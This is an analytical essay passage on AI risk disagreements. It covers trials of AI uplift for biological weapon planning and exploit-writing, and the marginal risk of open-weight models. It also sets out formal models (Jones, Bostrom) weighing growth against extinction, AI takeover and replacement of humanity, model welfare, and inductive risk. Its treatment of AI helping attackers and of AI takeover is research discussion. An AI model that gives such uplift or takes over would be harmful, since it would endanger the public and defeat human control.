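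Most of the disagreement about outbreaks probably had little to do with novices. Respondents considered a future trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group finished. Even that large a gap would raise the median forecast only from 0.3% to 0.7%. The risk also depends on how many people want to cause an outbreak, whether they can get the materials, and how often laboratories have accidents.

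Outside the survey, people agreed on the result but disagreed about its cause. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that some thought the result confirmed the importance of tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience and find hard to write down. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. The difference matters because better models would fix the second problem but might do little about the first.

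Rodriguez and colleagues, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They focused on a core task that began with a choice participants could work out entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many had hedged by requesting several options, and only 29 went on to use a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

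The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. This is good evidence that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. However, 41% is probably too high an estimate for everyone, because people who got the first stage right may also have been better at the second.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), all SecureBio staff, also argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the idea of a single barrier lumps together basic skills, which people can learn in weeks, and expert judgement, which takes years. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group managed a core task that specialists had expected to be hard for beginners, but only five of the group's 76 members completed all three core tasks in eight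 weeks.

Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Repeating the trial with newer models would test the two explanations well. The forecasters' median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would finish in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat, so they expected little change. Rodriguez and colleagues think future trials could find a larger effect. If a quarter of the AI group finished, the forecasters' prediction would have been far too low, after being far too high for the first trial.

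Such a repeat would also go out of date quickly. In an account by one of the people who set up the original trial, METR (2026) points out that four new frontier models appeared while it was running. The trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, whereas companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR suggests running large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use in between. Until then, anyone unwilling to accept a null result can object, usually correctly, that it describes last year's models.

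### Trials on paper

Developers mostly run quicker trials in which people write plans and experts grade them. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports several such trials, in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with access to Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors than people with only the internet. A similar experiment in 2023 found no significant difference, and Anthropic attributes the change to better models. Its 2024 laboratory pilot, with eight people, found no sign that AI helped.

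Anthropic tested biologists in April 2026 for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, its report on how it tested the new model. Biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task. Graders checked 18 points at which an error would guarantee failure.

Anthropic found that the 12 people who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 such errors and did significantly better than the six who had only the internet. Ten people using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. None of the participants wrote a protocol that would have worked. Anthropic had said it would consider an average below 1.8 errors notable, and the Mythos group's average was well above that.

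These numbers are rough. In an earlier trial, ten people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than the ten who later used its successor. But the successor was probably no worse. The earlier group had four days instead of three to fit in their 16 hours, and with ten people in each group, chance alone could explain a difference of one error.

The sceptic's main objection is that writing a good plan is much easier than carrying it out. Anthropic agrees that a large gap would remain between having a perfect protocol and carrying it out. A good score on paper is therefore quite likely even if models give little practical help. Suppose the chance of a good score is 90% if models do help and 60% if they don't. By Bayes' rule, the people at 80% and 20% would move to 86% and 27%, so the difference between them would again barely change.

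The laboratory trial studied novices, while the 2026 trial on paper studied trained biologists, who need less help and could probably make better use of it. Somebody who worries about trained attackers can therefore accept every number from the laboratory trial without becoming much less worried. METR thinks trials of expert teams will be much harder to run than trials of novices, partly because there is no agreed measure of success for original research.

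Expert opinion does not fill this gap very well. When Anthropic tested a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, three chemistry experts rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4. According to Anthropic, two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0, the score for a tool no more useful than textbooks or a simple web search.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The dispute over hacking moved faster and got closer to an answer. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it reported that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the think tank IAPS called on policymakers to treat the model, and the trend behind it, as a national security risk that needed urgent action.

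Within weeks, there was a reaction. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported in May that many security professionals were calmer than the governments and banks holding urgent meetings. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) cited outside tests suggesting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting flaws. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin, whom critics had accused of alarmism, put the chance that people had overstated Mythos' abilities at "50/50".

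In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and treated finding a weakness in a program separately from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. An attacker has to do both, but a model could be much better at one than the other.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about 15 tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap slightly, but the result fits tests by the British government's AI Security Institute. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

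Epoch AI also found two reasons why some people had seen no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some test results came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while the version companies received in April was much stronger. Several tests were also so easy that both models scored near the maximum. This part of the dispute was factual even in the narrow sense, and better measurement mostly settled it.

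The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had funded as much searching. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

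Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used and heavily checked code library, and raised four false alarms. The maintainers had already used other AI tools, and their lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos was better. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good. The result is weaker evidence about how Mythos compares with them, because any model would find little in code that other tools had already cleaned.

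Epoch AI concluded that the jump in exploiting software flaws was real but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The clearest advantages there were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. A fairer test would give an old and a new model the same budget and the same unchecked code. People on both sides could agree on that test in advance. Such an agreement is harder to arrange for biological weapons, because researchers can check whether an exploit works on the software but nobody can run a realistic trial of a biological attack.

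But trials with human hackers have some of the same problems as the laboratory trial. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial in which half the participants had AI tools, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The tools generally had no significant effect on whether people could complete a whole attack. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI, so the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit on those. The models were also older than Mythos Preview.

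Sceptics also pointed out that the release of GPT-5.5 had not led to a catastrophe, which is some evidence about how dangerous that model is. The lack of a catastrophe from Mythos Preview is much weaker evidence. Only selected organisations could use it, so people who thought it dangerous and people who thought it overrated would both have expected few attacks.

By September the comparison was out of date. OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of the tests that had shown Mythos Preview's lead most clearly. According to *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026), Astra was also the first OpenAI model to pass the company's own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Whether Mythos Preview had been seven months ahead of trend or three was now mostly a historical question. The dispute was now about how quickly defenders could repair their software once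 many attackers had such models.

### Open-weight models: compared with what?

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download, run and change the model. The developer can't take it back afterwards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that users can remove the safeguards and that the developer can't see what they do with the model. The November update of *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that people have already modified many open models to disable safeguards or perform harmful tasks, and that technical defences are still immature.

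Defenders of open models usually reply that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what would exist without it. If an attacker could do just as well with a search engine or an already public model, the release adds little risk. Critics can accept this principle and still disagree about how large the marginal risk is, because that depends on what the release is compared with.

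Suppose the chance of a serious attack in a given year is 10 in a million with no AI, 15 in a million with existing open models, and 16 in a million after a new release. The release adds 1 in a million compared with existing open models, while open models together now add 6 in a million compared with a world without AI. Both figures are correct. If ten developers each add 1 in a million, each can truthfully call its contribution small, but together they add 10 in a million, which is as large as the entire risk without AI.

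Researchers already measure AI against different baselines. Hong and colleagues compared it with the internet alone. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic measured biological uplift against the tools available in 2023. A new open model could look very helpful by that standard but add almost nothing to what another open model offered a month earlier.

The right comparison depends partly on who is deciding. A developer deciding whether to keep its model private needs to predict what other developers will release, because attackers could use those models instead. A government writing a rule for all developers can't treat future releases as inevitable, because the rule might prevent them. In Robert and Zeckhauser's terms, this is a dispute over scope, and more uplift trials won't settle it. The dispute is also about values if people disagree about whether a developer is to blame for enabling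 harm that somebody else would have enabled anyway.

Open models also catch up with closed ones, which complicates the comparison further. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate that open models are six months to a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. An ability that a company restricts in spring may therefore be available in a downloadable model by winter. Keeping a model closed then mainly gives defenders time, and how much that helps depends on what they do with it. Software companies can repair many flaws in six months, but preparing for a new disease could easily take longer.

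The laboratory trial is relevant to open models because its participants used models without safety classifiers, much as somebody might use an open model after removing its safeguards. If open models are less than a year behind, those available by mid-2026 should have been roughly as capable as the ones in the trial. The trial therefore suggests that those open models gave novices modest help at most.

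But novices may be the wrong people to study. Running and modifying the largest open models takes money and expertise, so the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* predicts that misuse will come mainly from well-resourced groups. Such groups could also retrain a model for their purpose, which nobody in the trial did. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

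A mistake is also harder to correct with an open model. METR's plan for regular trials depends on a company being able to tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. With open weights, the evidence has to come before release, when the least evidence is available.

### Rare events

Records of actual attacks would be better evidence than any trial, but there are too few. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm from such attacks "highly uncertain" because historical and empirical data are lacking. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse of open models is not evidence of safety.

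A year without a catastrophic attack is evidence of safety, but very weak evidence. Suppose two people disagree about whether open models have raised the risk of such an attack from 0.3% a year to 3%. The first thinks there is an 80% chance that they have, and the second thinks there is a 20% chance. A year without an attack has a 97% chance if the risk has risen and a 99.7% chance if it hasn't, so the first person's 80% falls only to 79.6%. Ten years without an attack would lower it to about 75%, and the second person's 20% to about 16%.

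A single attack in the first year would be ten times as likely if the more worrying view were right, so seeing one would move them to about 98% and 71%.

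## Formal models: opposite policies from the same predictions

Real opponents rarely accept each other's predictions, so trials and forecasting projects can't show what would remain of their dispute if they did. Formal models can show this. Several let the reader fix the growth and risk that AI would bring, then change one number that represents a value and see whether the best policy changes.

### Growth against extinction

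The Stanford economist Charles Jones built one of the simplest. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a society deciding how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption at a rate g and carries a risk δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀ × e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). Expected welfare is highest if society stops when

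v(c) = g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and a year of life is typically valued at $250,000, so v is now about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from further rises in income.

How fast v rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its worth. If someone's consumption doubles, the worth of one more dollar falls to half its earlier level when γ is 1, a quarter when γ is 2 and an eighth when γ is 3. The table gives the best policy for each value of γ when AI raises growth to 10% a year and the risk is 1% a year.

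| γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Every row uses the same predictions, but one person would accept a one-in-three chance of ending humanity and another would accept at most a one-in-fifty chance.

If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is below today's v of 6, so all three people would switch the AI off immediately. As with the rule B > pH, a difference in values matters only within a certain range of facts. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up", so we can't use the model to determine whether the real world is inside that range.

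γ is not purely a value either. Economists estimate it from the risks people take and the choices they make, so how risk-averse people are is a factual question. Whether a government should gamble with everyone's lives on the basis of the average person's γ is not.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) covers a related case, in which the yearly risk of extinction rises towards a ceiling as consumption grows. If risk aversion is above 1, society should tolerate only a very low ceiling, however much AI speeds up growth. If it is 1 or below, society should tolerate a much higher ceiling, and the speed of growth matters more. The same growth forecast can therefore change one person's preferred policy and barely affect another's, only because their values differ.

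### When AI also lengthens lives

Jones's second model has a single, one-time risk. Society should use the AI if the risk is below

1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI, if it goes well)

If γ = 2 and today's consumption is set at 1, a year of life at consumption c is worth 7 − 1/c. That is 6 today and stays below 7 however rich people become. Jones discounts later years by 1% and assumes a 1% death rate. Total welfare is then 325 with ordinary growth of 2% a year and 341.7 with growth of 10%, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise welfare only to 350 and the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

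Longer lives make a much bigger difference, because extra years don't lose their worth in the way that extra consumption does.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

How much the value parameter matters depends on a prediction about whether AI would halve the death rate. The acceptable risk is about 18 times as high at the top of the table as at the bottom if lives don't get longer, but only about twice as high if they do. People with quite different attitudes to wealth might therefore agree about AI if they were all convinced it would double their lifespans.

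### The best time to build superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which is ordinary ageing and disease. Bostrom supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if a successful superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it immediately then increases their life expectancy if the probability x that it kills everyone satisfies (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x is below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

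Those figures assume a choice between now and never. Bostrom then allows a delay, during which safety research reduces the risk. Let p₀ be the risk today, r the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The delay that gives people now alive the most years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, so that r is about 0.105. With m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400, the best delay is 8.1 months. By then the risk has fallen only to about 19%, but waiting longer would cost more lives than it saved.

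This formula leaves out future generations. Somebody who cares only about whether humanity has a long future would ignore individual deaths during the delay but count the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, k. Replacing both m₀ and m₀ − m₁ with k gives the best delay for this person. If k is 0.1%, an illustrative figure, the best delay is 29 years.

| What the decision-maker values | Best delay |
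| --- | --- |
| Years of life for people now alive | 8.1 months |
| The same, with later years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years |
| The same discounting, and life after a successful launch is twice as good | None |
| The same again, but each extra year of life adds less than the last | 1.1 years |
| Humanity's long-term survival | 29 years |

Every row assumes a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year. The first four delays, which are Bostrom's, differ by less than three years, while the last is decades longer. So whom we count matters far more here than how we value their years.

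Factual findings can still bring the recommended policies closer together. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay tends to reduce total existential risk if AI is dangerous relative to everything else, and to increase it if other technologies are worse. In the calculation above, the best delay falls to eight months only if the risk of extinction from other causes is about 2.4% a year. The 29-year delay also depends on safety research keeping up its pace for decades. Bostrom expects this research to progress quickly just after a system first becomes available and more slowly later, so he favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing briefly.

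These calculations are also easy to get wrong. Houlden (2024), in a post also called *The AI Dilemma*, extended Jones's model to include pauses, then found a coding error that had hidden some cases in which a pause was best.

### Whether future people count

Bostrom's 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste* makes the best-known case for counting future people. Faster technology might save billions of lives, but extinction would also prevent a future in space that could hold more than 10²³ people. If future lives matter as much as present ones, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than any benefit to people alive today.

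Counting future people can outweigh a very large difference in forecasts. Suppose a system would save 2 billion people from disease. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 20% and counts only the 8 billion people now alive expects to lose 1.6 billion lives, so they permit the system. Someone who puts the risk at 0.12% but also counts 8 trillion future people expects to lose about 9.6 billion, so they refuse it. The second person is more cautious despite thinking extinction 167 times less likely, and would still refuse if they counted only about 1.7 trillion people in all. The 20% and 0.12% figures are the final median forecasts of the two groups in the 2023 adversarial collaboration.

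If AI has no effect on other threats, then with 10²³ future people any risk above one in 50 trillion would be too high, and forecasts of 0.12% and 20% would both lead to refusing the system. But if AI would also prevent a 1% risk of extinction from war or pandemics, the future people also count in favor of the system. Someone who forecasts 0.12% should then permit it, and someone who forecasts 20% should refuse it. So two people who both give enormous weight to the future would disagree about policy because their predictions differ, as Friedman would expect.

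Jones also found that giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on how AI affects the death rate. With infinite consumption and γ = 2, the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves the death rate unchanged. If AI halves the death rate, the extra weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future generations would also live longer. The increase assumes that society must use AI now or never. If society could wait for a safer AI, future people would get their longer lives anyway.

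Matthew Barnett, who wants AI development to go faster, makes the strongest opposing case. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he argues that nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years, and that people rightly ignore such predictions when they discuss housing or war. An AI that killed everyone would also presumably survive and might build its own civilisation. This would be a disaster for 8 billion people, but it would not leave the universe empty, as an asteroid might.

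Barnett would accept a year's delay to reduce the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay to reduce it by one. This makes sense if only people now alive count. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 620 million in a decade, while cutting the risk by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million of the 8 billion people alive. If extinction would instead mean the loss of 62 billion lives, the decade's delay would be worth it. Reaching that total takes fewer than seven future people for each person alive today, and Barnett's estimates of what the delay would achieve don't have to change.

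A policy of spending money on safety can avoid this dispute. Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Even people who care only about the present generation have reason to spend a great deal if they think the risk is that high and the money would reduce it.

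### Whether AI systems count

Barnett's argument about replacement raises the question of whether a civilisation of AIs would have any value. The loss from an AI takeover is 8 billion lives if that civilisation would be as valuable as a human one, but could be 10²³ lives, more than 12 trillion times as many, if it would be worthless. Plausible forecasts differ by a far smaller factor.

The dispute over today's models is more modest. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban, effective 12 November, on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. According to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026), the ban applies only in extreme cases, and Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings,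 but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (2026) reports that he also thinks telling models in training that their welfare matters will make them very hard to control.

Both of Suleyman's objections are factual claims, although nobody knows how to test the first one properly. Anthropic could agree that its models are probably not conscious and still ban needless cruelty, because a small chance of preventing real suffering may justify a rule that has almost no downside for users. Suleyman expects the downside to be large. So this dispute fits the reduction fairly well.

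Even if everyone agreed that a model could suffer, they would still have to make a moral judgment about whether its suffering matters as much as a person's, and whether a million copies matter a million times as much as one. Barnett sees no reason to think that biological brains have a special quality that sufficiently sophisticated AIs would lack. On this view, a preference for humans needs some other justification. Charlie Guthmann offered one in reply to Barnett's post, arguing that a person's values don't disappear when that person dies, and that an AI that wiped out humanity would probably use the world's resources in ways that serve those values badly. This argument is partly a prediction about what the AI would do, but someone could expect AIs to be happy and still want the future to belong to humans.

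### Who gains and who loses

People with the same predictions and attitude to risk may still want different policies because their circumstances differ. In Jones's first model, with γ = 2 and a risk of 2% a year, an American with average consumption would switch the AI off immediately. Someone with half that consumption would run it for about five years, because a rise in income is worth more to them.

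Bostrom's formula also gives different answers depending on how long a person has left to live. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, as before, someone with ten years left should want an immediate launch, and would want one at any risk up to 48%. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait about four years. The two could agree on every fact and on the value of a year of life, so this is a conflict of interests. It becomes a dispute over values when a government has to decide how much weight to give each of them.

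Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. The strongest reply is that everyone would share the risk of extinction but might not share the benefits. A farm worker in a poor country faces the same risk as a shareholder in an AI company and may wait much longer for new medicines. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading country and the people who build the system could gain a disproportionate share, but leaves this out of the analysis. Even people who agree on how widely the benefits would spread could disagree about how unequal they can be before the gamble becomes unfair.

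The models also don't account for how a loss is spread. Bostrom notes that the risk of extinction could stand for the expected share of people who die. Then killing 96% of people for certain would be worthwhile if the other 4% each lived for 1,400 years, because the average would rise from 40 years to 56. Almost nobody would accept that trade. Jones's model likewise treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. Jones says many people instinctively treat the two differently, which could mean accepting less risk.

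### Who may take the risk

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, criticizes Bostrom on the grounds that a patient decides whether to have surgery, but most people would have no say in the launch of a superintelligence. He argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he gives the example of a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse, and the driver would obviously be wrong to go ahead without asking.

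The example makes refusal easy because five minutes is a trivial benefit. If one passenger were having a heart attack and the bridge would stay up for an hour, the others might well agree to jump. Häggström's main point is that the driver should ask them even then. Someone who agrees can accept every estimate in Bostrom's model, and even that an early launch is in most people's interest, yet still oppose a launch that a company decides on alone.

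The best reply is that people don't consent to delay either. By Bostrom's figures, 170,000 people die every day, and a majority that votes for delay imposes some of those deaths on the minority. Barnett adds that restricting AI requires coercion and prefers to start from a presumption of liberty. Better estimates of the risk can't settle this argument, because the two sides disagree about whether people need permission to build the system or to stop others from building it.

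Häggström also makes a factual claim that a survey could test: most people would refuse to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. If a large majority favoured the gamble, that should satisfy Häggström's condition, so what the public wants is a potential crux here, even though the reason for asking them is moral.

### People who agree that AI will transform society

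Formal models can isolate values, but they can't show how often real disputes depend on them. Kapoor and colleagues offer better evidence on that. They place company heads and critics in a single group, and they agree with both that AI will be transformative. Yet the company heads and the critics want opposite policies, and Kapoor and colleagues want a third policy, which is to reform institutions and make society more resilient to whatever AI does.

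Much of the difference still comes from predictions. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that restricting access or aligning the models will be enough. Because they expect institutions to limit what AI can do, they think reform is worth the effort. Someone who expects superintelligence to overcome those limits has little reason to spend years on reform.

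Many people also expect an explosion in progress once AI can automate AI research. Kapoor and colleagues think current tests overstate how close such automation is, because most use tasks with easily checked answers. In their own first tests, agents had to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor's team plans to repeat the tests with better models, so this disagreement could narrow within a few years.

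Disputes about AI in medicine involve values as well as facts. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and others reply that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether testing could become faster, for instance by replacing some of it with computer simulation. The reliability of the simulations is a factual question, but people who agree on it could still disagree about how many patients a regulator may expose to a dangerous drug to save others sooner, because that depends on values.

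Their example of self-driving cars is less convincing. They treat resistance to cars that are safer than human drivers as a defence of the status quo for its own sake, but a critic could accept the accident figures and still worry about who would lose out, such as people who drive for a living.

### Would better facts change the values?

A defender of the reduction can reply that many of these values rest on factual mistakes and would shift if people knew more. Barnett similarly argues that the question of delay depends on parameters people have to estimate empirically. Caplan reasons the same way when he says that studying health economics changes what students think about the value of life.

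The reply sometimes works. Bostrom considers the view that life after about 70 adds little to what a person has already had, which would favour a later launch. He suggests that people believe this because old age now brings illness and loneliness, and cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, and the people making decisions on their behalf underestimated how much the patients wanted to live. Someone who learned this might well drop the view that life after 70 adds little.

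The reply is also fairly strong when applied to AI welfare. If scientists could show that no current model feels anything, most of the case for protecting them would disappear. If they showed that some models suffer, many people who now find the subject absurd would probably change their minds.

It is much weaker for future people. Suppose everyone learned that exactly 10²³ people will live if humanity survives this century. Some would conclude that extinction would be almost infinitely bad. Others would still say that people who never exist don't miss anything, and the discovery wouldn't show that they are wrong.

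Bostrom's work comes close to testing this. In 2013 he wrote that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. His 2026 paper mostly favours moving quickly, although according to Häggström, Bostrom still thinks a premature superintelligence could quite plausibly cause human extinction. The biggest change is whose interests the calculation includes. Bostrom says the paper leaves future generations for later work and does not support any particular policy, so it is not evidence that his values have changed. But it shows that someone who knows the arguments on both sides very well can reach opposite answers by counting different people.

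## Philosophy and psychology: how values affect what is accepted as fact

Friedman's claim assumes that people can work out what is true separately from deciding what they want. Some philosophers doubt this, because anyone who calls a claim well established has already judged how bad it would be to be wrong. Psychologists have also found that people's moral and political views can change what they think the evidence shows. Both problems make it harder to separate predictions from values in a dispute about AI.

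### How much evidence is enough?

The philosopher Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, pointed out that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

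Suppose somebody has to decide whether to accept the claim that an AI system is safe. A false alarm (rejecting the claim when it is true) costs 1, and a false assurance (accepting it when it is false) costs k. If q is the probability that the system is safe, accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − q) × k and rejecting it has an expected cost of q. Accepting is better when

q > k/(k + 1)

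The right-hand side is the acceptance threshold: how probable a claim must be before someone acts as if it were true.

Suppose the evidence makes it 95% likely that the system is safe. For someone with k = 9, the threshold is 90%. Accepting the claim that it is safe has an expected loss of 0.45 and rejecting it 0.95, so this person accepts it. For someone with k = 99, the threshold is 99%. Accepting has an expected loss of 4.95, so this person rejects it. The two agree on the probability and differ only in how bad they think a false assurance would be. They may still sound as if they disagree about the system, because one will probably say that it is safe and the other that nobody has shown it to be safe.

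This is the rule B > pH in another form. Wrongly refusing a system loses the benefit B, while wrongly permitting it causes a net loss of H − B, so k = (H − B)/B. The highest acceptable probability of disaster is therefore 1/(k + 1) = B/H. With B = 1 and H = 100, k is 99, and a 99% acceptance threshold is the same as a 1% tolerance threshold.

In Rudner's argument, a high k is a reason to demand more evidence that a system is safe, but it is not evidence that the system is dangerous.

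### Should scientists just report the probability?

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that a scientist can report a probability, such as 95%, and leave the value judgement to whoever uses it. In his example, a physician wants to know whether a batch of polio vaccine is safe for children, and a vet wants to know whether it is safe for pet monkeys. If the scientist simply declares the batch safe, the standard may be too low for the children, but the strictest standard will be too high for the monkeys. A probability lets the physician and the vet each apply their own threshold.

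The problem is worse for scientific laws, because people use them for so many purposes that nobody could list all the harms a mistake could cause. The same is true of a general-purpose AI model. A hospital that uses it to suggest drug doses needs much more assurance than a company that uses it to write marketing copy.

Rudner had already answered this objection. A scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95%, and has to decide whether the evidence for it is strong enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he counted Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his view, and admitted that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

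I think Jeffrey is right on the narrow point. Someone can be 95% confident of something without accepting a second claim about their own confidence. But publishing a number is an action, and somebody has to decide when to stop checking it. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, arguing that for practical reasons they can't avoid value judgements. For example, an adviser may have to describe a risk as "low", "medium" or "high". If the adviser's real view falls between two categories, choosing one means deciding whether it would be better to overstate the risk or understate it.

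### Value judgements inside the research

Heather Douglas made a stronger objection to Jeffrey in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. Scientists risk error throughout a study, when they choose a method, classify the data and interpret the results. The probability that reaches the physician and the vet therefore depends on many earlier choices that neither can see.

Douglas's main example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who gave dioxin to rats for two years. American regulators relied heavily on its counts of liver tumours in female rats. A pathologist re-examined the same slides in 1980 for the Environmental Protection Agency, and seven more did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three readings gave different numbers of tumours. The seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify the growths, so they decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its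 regulation after the new count.

A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will rarely raise a false alarm but may miss real cancers, and calling them all malignant has the opposite effect. Hiding which rats received dioxin would normally spread the errors evenly across both groups. That could not fully work here, because the higher doses also caused visible liver damage, and most of the borderline growths were in the high-dose rats.

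The choice of a significance level involves the same trade-off. The laboratory trial of AI and novices used the conventional 5% test, which limits the chance of finding an effect that does not exist, but it would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds of finishing. A looser test would have been less likely to miss a real effect but more likely to find a false one. Someone who worries more about biological weapons than about needless restrictions might prefer the looser test.

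Careful reporting can undo much of this. The trial's researchers published their estimates with intervals, so a reader who dislikes the 5% test can ignore it. A reader of the rat study would need the slides to set aside the judgements made in it. Douglas's argument is therefore strongest where research depends on judgement that others cannot easily repeat, such as an expert's grading of whether a model's answer would help an attacker.

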